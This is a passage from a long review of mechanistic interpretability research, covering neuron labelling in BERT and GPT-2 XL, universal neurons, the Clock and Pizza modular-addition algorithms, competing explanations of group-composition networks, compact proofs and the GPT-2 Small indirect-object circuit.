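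Other neurons behaved similarly, showing an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections with 624,712 sentences in total. Two people judged each list of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones, which served as a baseline. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists from neurons, 27 of 33 from random directions and 4 of 29 lists of random sentences. The top sentences did resemble each other, but neurons were no better than random directions at finding sentences with a common theme.

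Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be alike. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ between collections. Some of the patterns may have been imaginary, since one judge found an average of 0.56 patterns per list and another found 1.6.

The random-direction result seems to contradict *Network Dissection*, in which rotating the units of an image network removed most of the concept detectors. One likely reason is that "neuron" means something different here. Neuron 221 is one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final representation of a sentence, not a neuron in a feed-forward layer. Each feed-forward neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons. The BERT result is therefore weak evidence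 about feed-forward neurons, but the warning about using a single collection applies to both.

The study also found some directions with a stable meaning. In about 1.6% of the pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased in all four collections. This share is far higher than chance would produce.

### GPT-4 labels every neuron in GPT-2 XL

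In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the whole process at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL and score its own labels. For each neuron:

1. GPT-4 reads text excerpts marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 then gets the label and ten other excerpts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random, and guesses the neuron's activation on each token.
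3. The score is the correlation between the guessed and actual activations, so 1 is perfect.

A wrong label can easily get a perfect score. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". With made-up activations, the scoring might look like this:

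| Text | Actual activation | Guess from the label | Part of the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five top excerpts, all with "2000" | 10 on "2000" | 10 on "2000" | Yes |
| Five random excerpts, with neither year | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| An excerpt with "2001" | 0 | 10 on "2001" | Almost never |

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it. The other 99.5% of the time, the label scores 1 even though half of it is wrong. The score can also miss activations that the label leaves out. If the neuron also activated weakly on "pizza", the score would probably not reflect this, because the ten excerpts would probably not contain the word.

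Even on this lenient test, only about 1,700 labels (0.6% of the total) scored 0.8 or higher. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing the neurons' activations on them.

### Testing the best labels

Four months later, Huang and colleagues tested 300 of those 1,700 labels, chosen at random. OpenAI had released all the labels, and two of the original researchers discussed the test with Huang's team.

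To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. The neuron activated on only 64% of these. To look for false negatives, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each fitted the label. Only 50% did. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not in a sentence about Thursday.

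The labels had an average F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons, so they contain some information about their neurons. The test is also strict, because it counts any activation above zero. GPT-4 wrote the labels to describe strong activations, so a neuron could fail the test because of weak activations that hardly affect the model. But the strictness of the test can't explain why the neurons so often stayed inactive on text that fitted their labels.

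More worryingly, GPT-4's own score didn't help identify the better labels among the 300. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range, but a user who kept only the top-scoring labels would still have had many bad ones.

In a second, causal test, Huang and colleagues copied neuron values from one prompt into another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, copying in their values from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The test covered groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places. In most tasks, the neurons whose labels best matched the concept had about as much effect as random neurons, though those with labels about numbers did somewhat better.

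The researchers got much better results with a simpler method, choosing neurons that activated on the relevant words in the prompts and not on other words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect. The comparison favours this method because it used the test prompts themselves to choose neurons. Still, the result shows that some groups of neurons have the expected effect and that GPT-4's labels were a poor way to find them. However, the groups contained hundreds of neurons, and no single neuron changed the model's behaviour in any task.

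Some labels are also too vague to test properly. Over 30% contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language could be better than English for writing explanations.

### Automatic labelling since then

Most automatic labelling still builds on OpenAI's method, according to *Circuit Insights* (2025). Researchers have applied this method to sparse autoencoder latents, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), and have fine-tuned smaller models to write the labels.

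Several newer methods give a neuron more than one label. *Circuit Insights* describes one that samples text from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts it into five groups by meaning and labels each group. *NeuronScope* (2026) has several language-model agents propose labels, split them into simpler ones and revise each against the neuron's activations. Using several labels should help with polysemantic neurons. But *NeuronScope* still defines a neuron's behaviour by the text that activates it strongly, and extra labels won't reveal a meaning that appears only in text nobody searched.

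*ADAG* (2026) addresses the other weakness, that a label for what activates a neuron may not describe what the neuron does. It gives each neuron two labels, one for the text that activates it and one for the next tokens it makes more or less likely. The second label is closer to what the causal test measured.

Neuron labels are still hard to check. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues that existing methods for image networks don't establish whether a neuron encodes the concept in its label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (October 2026) concerns "structural shortcuts" in the data used to evaluate labels. An automatic label is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about a neuron, but a high score is not enough to confirm it.

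### Looking for the same neuron in another model

Even a perfect label describes a neuron in only one set of weights. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) examined how many neurons have counterparts when the same model is retrained from a different random seed. They used five versions of GPT-2 Medium with the same design and training data. These conditions favour finding counterparts, so models that differ more should have fewer matching neurons.

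They ran 100 million tokens through all five models. For each neuron $i$ in the first model, they searched every neuron $j$ in another model $m$ for the one whose activations correlated best with it. The best of 98,304 candidates will look fairly good by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. They called the average difference the *excess correlation*:

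$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture. A neuron counted as *universal* if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons met this threshold, or about 1.3% (the paper gives 1.23%). The share was 1.26% for Pythia 160M and 4.16% for GPT-2 Small.

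The cutoff is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the measure to five versions of GPT-2 Small with three cutoffs. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons passed at 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. The 5.7% is slightly above the original 4.16%, perhaps because Nandan, Chou and colleagues used only 5 million tokens and scored each pair of models separately. At every cutoff, most neurons have no close counterpart.

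The neurons that recur are unusually easy to interpret. Many activate on a single word, and for 18 of the 26 letters, at least one neuron activates more strongly on tokens starting with that letter. Others activate on medical text, on places in Canada or after a comma. Many activate on non-English text and may be related to the German neuron in Pythia 70M.

Some neurons are easier to describe by their effects. One neuron in GPT-2 Medium's last layer barely favours any next token over another. When Gurnee and colleagues raised its activation, the model's next-token probabilities became more even, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. They compared it with twenty random neurons from the last two layers. GPT-2 Small had a similar neuron, paired with one that had the opposite effect.

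Universal neurons are also fairly stable during training. Nandan and colleagues compared snapshots taken a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, and found that over 80% of the universal neurons in one snapshot were still universal in a later one. In the last two layers, over 90% were still universal.

Their ablation result is harder to believe. They report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 Small works almost normally without about 95% of its feed-forward neurons. The comparison group may have been smaller than the text implies, and someone should repeat the test before relying on it.

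### Stable procedures with changing parts

Two models, or one model at different points in training, might use the same procedure but different parts. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights throughout training on 300 billion tokens. They tracked attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, not single neurons.

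One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia 160M, some heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. One head began doing this after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion, yet the model could still do the task. On another task, one head gradually stopped predicting the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", just as a head in a later layer got better at it.

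Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the procedure had changed. They identified the three main steps the model used for the name task at the end of training, then measured in earlier snapshots how much of the effect at each step came from the expected types of head. Once the circuit had formed, these shares were stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. Models of other sizes used much the same steps, although Pythia 160M lacked one type of head that the larger models had.

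This is good evidence that the main steps stayed the same while the heads performing them changed. But it covers only one simple task in one family of models, and with a share of 50%, much of the answer could come from other routes.

### Ways in which two models can match

If the parts can change, it isn't obvious what it means for two models to have "the same circuit". In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five ways a finding might carry over from one model to another. Trott uses induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, as a promising example.

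| Axis | What would match | Induction heads, according to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some part does the same job | Present in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | It appears at a similar point in training | Similar timing |
| Positional | It is at a similar depth | Similar relative depth |
| Relational | It works with similar parts | Depend on heads that attend to the previous token |
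| Configurational | It has a similar geometry, for example in the weights | Not part of Trott's case |

Trott examined when and where heads that attend to the previous token form, using nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens in nearly every case. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads became more selective. Position was less consistent than timing. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

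The timing result is a little less striking than it sounds, because any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate well. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. Still, the test shows why the axes are worth separating. The claim that Pythia models develop a previous-token head after about 2 billion tokens held up across seeds, but the claim that the head is in layer 3 did not.

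One objection is that automated tools could soon map every new model from scratch, so nobody would need to generalise. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the maps agree and differ.

### Is a numbered neuron the wrong level of description?

Biderman and colleagues argue that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level, because a scientific theory should describe what stays the same between models. They cite Tigges and colleagues as finding that the neurons in a circuit fluctuate, but that study tracked attention heads and layers, not neurons. The low share of universal neurons supports their argument better, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for most network behaviours.

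That conclusion is reasonable for claims about language models in general, but the correlation test detects only one-to-one matches, so it would miss a neuron whose function is shared among several neurons in another model. Studying sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, since autoencoders trained from different seeds can also learn different latents.

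The best evidence in favour of neurons comes from Arora and colleagues, who compared them with sparse-autoencoder latents as building blocks for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons by an attribution method, kept the top ones and held the rest at their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating those neurons instead removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of latents were no smaller than the circuits made of neurons.

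Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used a feed-forward layer's outputs instead of the activations inside it. Circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many parts. Neurons also have a practical advantage over latents because they are part of the original model, while a sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's internal values.

Researchers can therefore describe one model well in terms of its numbered neurons, even though the numbers don't carry over to a retrained copy. To learn how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "has" and "have", for example, they can list the neurons involved and test them.

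## Two peer-reviewed explanations of one small network, and a third that reconciled them

Some researchers avoid the difficulties of large models by studying networks with a few hundred neurons, trained on mathematical tasks with so few possible inputs that they can test them all. If interpretability researchers can agree on a complete explanation of any network, they should be able to do so for one this small.

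### Addition on a circle

One such task is *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 4 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the attention-based design behind most language models) on sums that wrap round at 113. The network had 512 neurons, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. It started getting the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

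The researchers then worked out how the network added. It treats each number as an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. If numbers wrap round at $n$, the score for each candidate answer $c$ is roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, each $k$ is a frequency that the network has learned and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term peaks at the right answer.

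Take $n=7$, $a=3$ and $b=6$. The sum is 9, which wraps round to 2.

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine for $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Cosine for $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one cosine, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next best answer. With two, the lead grows to 1.60, because both cosines peak at the right answer, while wrong answers that score high on one score lower on the other. The real network used five frequencies.

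To get the cosine of a sum, the network uses a rule from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Its *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for each input, contain the sines and cosines on the right. The later layers combine them.

The evidence for this account is strong. The five-cosine formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies seriously hurt the network's performance, and removing everything except those five cut its loss by 70%.

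### A second way to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on sums that wrap round at 59. In a network with ordinary attention, they found the method described above, which they called the Clock. When they fixed the attention to give every input equal weight, they found a different method, the Pizza.

The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both equal 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line from the centre to 2. The direction of the midpoint therefore gives the answer, except when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, although their sums are 8 and 10.

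This weakness shows in the scores. The Pizza formula multiplies each cosine by $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$, which falls to zero for numbers opposite each other on that cosine's circle. It explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. The network compensated by using several circles, since numbers opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. It got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three.

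A researcher who knew only the Clock might have accepted the 75% as a reasonable fit and attributed the rest to noise. Zhong and colleagues found that strengthening attention moved networks from Pizza to Clock, and that wider networks switched only at higher attention strength. These findings cover only the networks that arranged the numbers in circles. About two thirds of their one-layer transformers arranged them in some other way, such as along a line, and the researchers left most of those unexplained.

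### Shuffling cards with matrices

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set with a rule for combining any two members to get another member. A group also needs a member that changes nothing and a way to undo each member, and when several members are combined in order, how they are grouped must not affect the result.

The six ways to shuffle three cards form a group. Swapping the first two cards of ABC and then the last two gives BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so order matters, unlike in addition. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, which gives 14,400 ordered pairs of shuffles.

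Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one layer of 128 neurons to combine shuffles of five cards. They explained the network using *representations*, which assign a matrix to each member of a group, here each shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. For example, if three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe.

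They proposed that the network, given shuffles $a$ and $b$:

1. looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$;
2. multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, the matrix for the combined shuffle;
3. scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$.

If $c$ is right, undoing it returns every card to its starting position, and the matrix for "no change" has the largest trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case.

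Two representations explained nearly all of the variation in the embeddings and 84.8% of that in the scores. The researchers recovered the matrices for $ab$ from the neurons' activations, and ablating the part that carried the main representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They found the same pattern in networks trained on six other groups, although which representations the networks used varied with the seed. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

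Each neuron in this network just adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Chughtai and colleagues did not show how such neurons carry out the second step in their account, multiplying matrices.

### Shuffling cards with cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on five cards and 100 on six, and came to a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. Both papers passed peer review at the same machine-learning conference, a year apart.

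Their explanation uses *subgroups*, which are smaller groups inside a group. Doing nothing and swapping the first two cards are the two shuffles of ABC that leave C last, and together they form a subgroup. Following each with a swap of the last two cards gives the two shuffles that put C second, which form a *coset* of that subgroup. The six shuffles divide into three cosets by where C ends up.

A neuron can use cosets to detect whether a combined shuffle puts C first. This happens only if the first shuffle moves C to the place from which the second shuffle takes its front card. Suppose the neuron's two inputs are:

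| Place | Input if the first shuffle moves C there | Input if the second shuffle takes its front card from there |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −2 |
| Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −2 | 2 |

If the places match, the inputs cancel and the neuron stays at zero. Otherwise, the total is positive or negative. A positive total activates the neuron, which lowers the score of every answer with C first. A second neuron with the signs reversed does the same for negative totals. Five cards and five places give 25 such tests, which are enough to identify any shuffle.

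Stander and colleagues compared each neuron's inputs with all 156 subgroups of the five-card group. In over 99.2% of neurons across all their networks, the inputs varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and in most neurons they were almost constant within each coset. Ablating the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. They found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, apart from a simple representation that records whether a shuffle is odd or even.

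### Why the evidence did not decide between them

Almost all the evidence that the network uses matrices also fits the explanation that it uses cosets. With the main representation for five cards, the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$ is the number of cards that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, minus one. A network that counted matching cards would therefore produce the same scores without using a matrix. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this. The ablations didn't distinguish the two explanations either, because both depend on much the same weights.

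Cosets explain why a neuron's inputs take only a few values, which the matrix account did not predict. But they don't fully explain why each neuron uses just one representation, because a pattern that is constant on cosets normally mixes at least two.

Stander and colleagues also ran interventions designed to break a coset circuit in predictable ways, and the networks behaved as expected. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these tests on modular addition with 53 numbers. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except itself and the single element zero, so a network can't be using cosets in this sense. The test is therefore a null baseline, and these are the average accuracies over 128 runs on each task:

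| Intervention | Five-card shuffles | Addition with 53 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had the same direction of effect. Stander and colleagues had also found that the loss fell when neurons turned negative totals positive instead of setting them to zero, and had cited this as a result that the matrix account didn't predict. The same change lowered the loss in the addition networks. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but their results supported it only weakly.

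The two teams published contradictory explanations even though few interpretability researchers will ever work under better conditions. The network had 128 neurons, the teams could run every input, and mathematicians have studied the task for over a century. The teams were on good terms, and Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back. Their disagreement shows that a good fit backed by successful ablations isn't enough to rule out a rival explanation, though it doesn't show that explanations of larger models are wrong. Lan and colleagues open their case for auditing interpretability papers with this dispute.

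### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues found that the two teams had each described part of the same structure. In the triangle picture, a shuffle's matrix describes how all three corners move among themselves, while a coset records where one corner goes. For five cards, the corners become five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input has both published properties exactly when it comes from a representation that moves a small set of points in this way.

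They also worked out how the neurons fit together, which neither earlier paper had done. Under the coset explanation, each neuron can use any numbers that cancel at the right times. Wu and colleagues found that, in many networks, the neurons in a circuit all share one set of numbers (like the 2, 0 and −2 in the example), with at least one neuron for every pair of points. In such a circuit, the score for $c$ depends only on how $c$ differs from the right answer, whichever two shuffles produced that answer.

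This account explains why Chughtai and colleagues had earlier seen networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The first has a set of 5 points and needs at least 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 points and 100 neurons, most of the 128 available.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues used *compact proofs*, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A program uses an explanation to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. It works in four steps:

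1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of the runner-up's in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the limit. The real network must get these right.

A false explanation produces a poor guarantee, such as "at least 0% correct", but not a false one, because the third step allows for every difference between the two networks. The proof also has to be faster than running every input, which gives a perfect guarantee without any explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

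Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles. Running every input took 2.20 seconds per network on average. The proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds, partly because the idealised network needs checking on only one pair of shuffles. This proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but close to zero for about half, so the average guarantee was only 50.4%. The coset proof guaranteed 0% for every network.

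The high guarantees are strong evidence for the new explanation in those 45 networks. The zeros for cosets are weaker evidence against the coset explanation, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. All 100 networks had both of the properties that the earlier teams reported, but 45 visibly departed from Wu and colleagues' own explanation, for example by using different numbers in different neurons. The reconciliation is therefore convincing for about half the networks, and the rest still need an explanation.

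Compact proofs will be hard to use on large models. The 2024 paper that introduced them found that small unexplained errors add up and weaken the guarantee. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main bottleneck is that each proof must be written by hand.

### Whether the two addition algorithms are one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later challenged the split between Clock and Pizza. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to an "approximate coset", a set of numbers close together on that frequency's circle, and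 the answer is where these sets overlap. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$, as they predicted.

This extends a form of the coset idea to prime numbers such as 59, where exact cosets don't help. The template is broad, and McCracken and colleagues wrote that circuits as different as Clock and Pizza could implement it, so it doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues' finding of two methods.

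Seven months later, mostly the same team followed with *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined the inputs to the neurons for one frequency in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. These inputs formed a flat disc in both the Clock and Pizza networks, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

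They make a good case that the two networks represent the inputs in the same way at that stage, but it is less clear that the networks are the same from start to finish. Zhong and colleagues had measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the score for the right answer was of the distance between $a$ and $b$. They got 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. That difference remains even if the networks share a disc, so whether there is one algorithm or two depends partly on how much of the computation has to match.

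Theorists studying groups in general now mostly build on the combined account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the matrix and coset explanations, and analyses how representations emerge during training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also studies how they emerge, for any finite group. Nobody can yet predict which representations a given seed will produce, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem. Which representations a network learns can matter, because two networks with equally low training loss may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

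## One language-model circuit analysed thousands of ways

A language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so researchers looking for circuits usually pick one behaviour and a narrow set of prompts. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), the most studied language-model circuit handles the name task that Tigges and colleagues used to compare Pythia models. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call the task *indirect object identification* (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object.

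### The original circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, does this task. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these prompts, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 between the two scores.

They then worked backwards from the output with *path patching*, a form of activation patching that copies a head's output only into chosen later parts of the model. The copied values came from prompts with three different names, which have the same grammar but no right answer. They first found the heads that directly changed the score gap, then the heads that influenced those, and so on. In total, they found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

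| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads and induction heads | 7 | Signal that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |
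| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the right name |

If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it, and it did. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead lowered the figure to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the test is still a useful check because the prompts played no part in the search for the circuit.

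They also proposed three tests for any circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average score gap, and let $F(C)$ be the average gap when the heads in circuit $C$ work normally and every other head is held at its average value on the three-name prompts.

- *Faithfulness* requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the gap.
- *Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same set of heads $K$, so $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K$. It was small for random sets and for whole groups, but a search for the worst case found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original gap.
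- *Minimality* requires every head to make a difference once some set of other heads is gone. Each head changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size.

The circuit therefore failed the hardest completeness test. That test is needed because backup heads can compensate for removed heads, and removing all three name movers reduced the score gap by only 5%. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score gap, closer than the 26-head circuit, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone despite being less complete.

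Wang and colleagues also left the feed-forward layers running normally throughout. Removing every feed-forward layer except the first made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit explains only what the attention heads contribute to the computation.

### Patching a direction that normally does nothing

The S-inhibition heads mostly carry information about whether the repeated name came first or second. A single direction could encode that information, and researchers can patch one direction without changing the rest of a layer's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can have the expected effect on the output even when the model doesn't normally use that direction to carry the information.

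They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x,0,x)$ and outputs $0h_1+2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. Only $h_3$ carries the signal. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from a run on 5, along a direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally:

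$$(1,0,1)\rightarrow(3,2,1),\qquad \text{output}=2\times2+1=5$$

The variation in $h_1$ has activated the normally dormant $h_2$, while $h_3$ hasn't changed. The output is now 5, as it would be if the researcher had found where the network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small using *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. They searched a feed-forward layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where the original study had found no significant contribution. They also searched the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. These figures show how much each patch reduced the score gap on average. Above 100%, the model tends to prefer the wrong name, which is the intended effect.

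| Patched values | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its causally disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All values at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

One direction in the feed-forward layer seemed to have a far larger effect than the whole layer. However, the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the search can find such directions even when the layer has learned nothing. The result for the residual-stream direction was much more robust.

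Hase and colleagues found that ROME, the method for editing facts, works at layers where tracing shows little sign of the fact. The same mathematics may explain this result. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to intervening on one direction, so it can also work through a dormant pathway.

Two months later, several of the developers of DAS argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) that these results are facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. They showed that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects the good direction in the tiny network, where patching $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 after the removal. They also noted that the feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpreted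 as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component rarely changes an answer alone, but that three with effects this large would.

Wu and colleagues reran the search, and their patches changed the model's answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%. They are right that the removal test isn't enough to reject a direction. But the results from the whole-layer patch and the random weights are separate evidence, and both suggest that a successful patch along a trained direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

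The reply also partly replicated the original circuit. In layer 8, leaving out either of the two S-inhibition heads harmed the search for the position signal most. Yet patching those two heads together changed the answer less than 20% of the time, and most of the layer's other heads contributed too. The heads that Wang and colleagues named stand out, but they have less effect on their own than a diagram of the circuit might suggest.

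An AI agent that "rediscovered" this circuit would provide much weaker evidence, because its model may be able to state the expected result before running any experiment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a GPT-5 answer that describes the circuit's main groups and lists particular heads, citing earlier work on GPT-2 Small.

### Scores that change with the ablation

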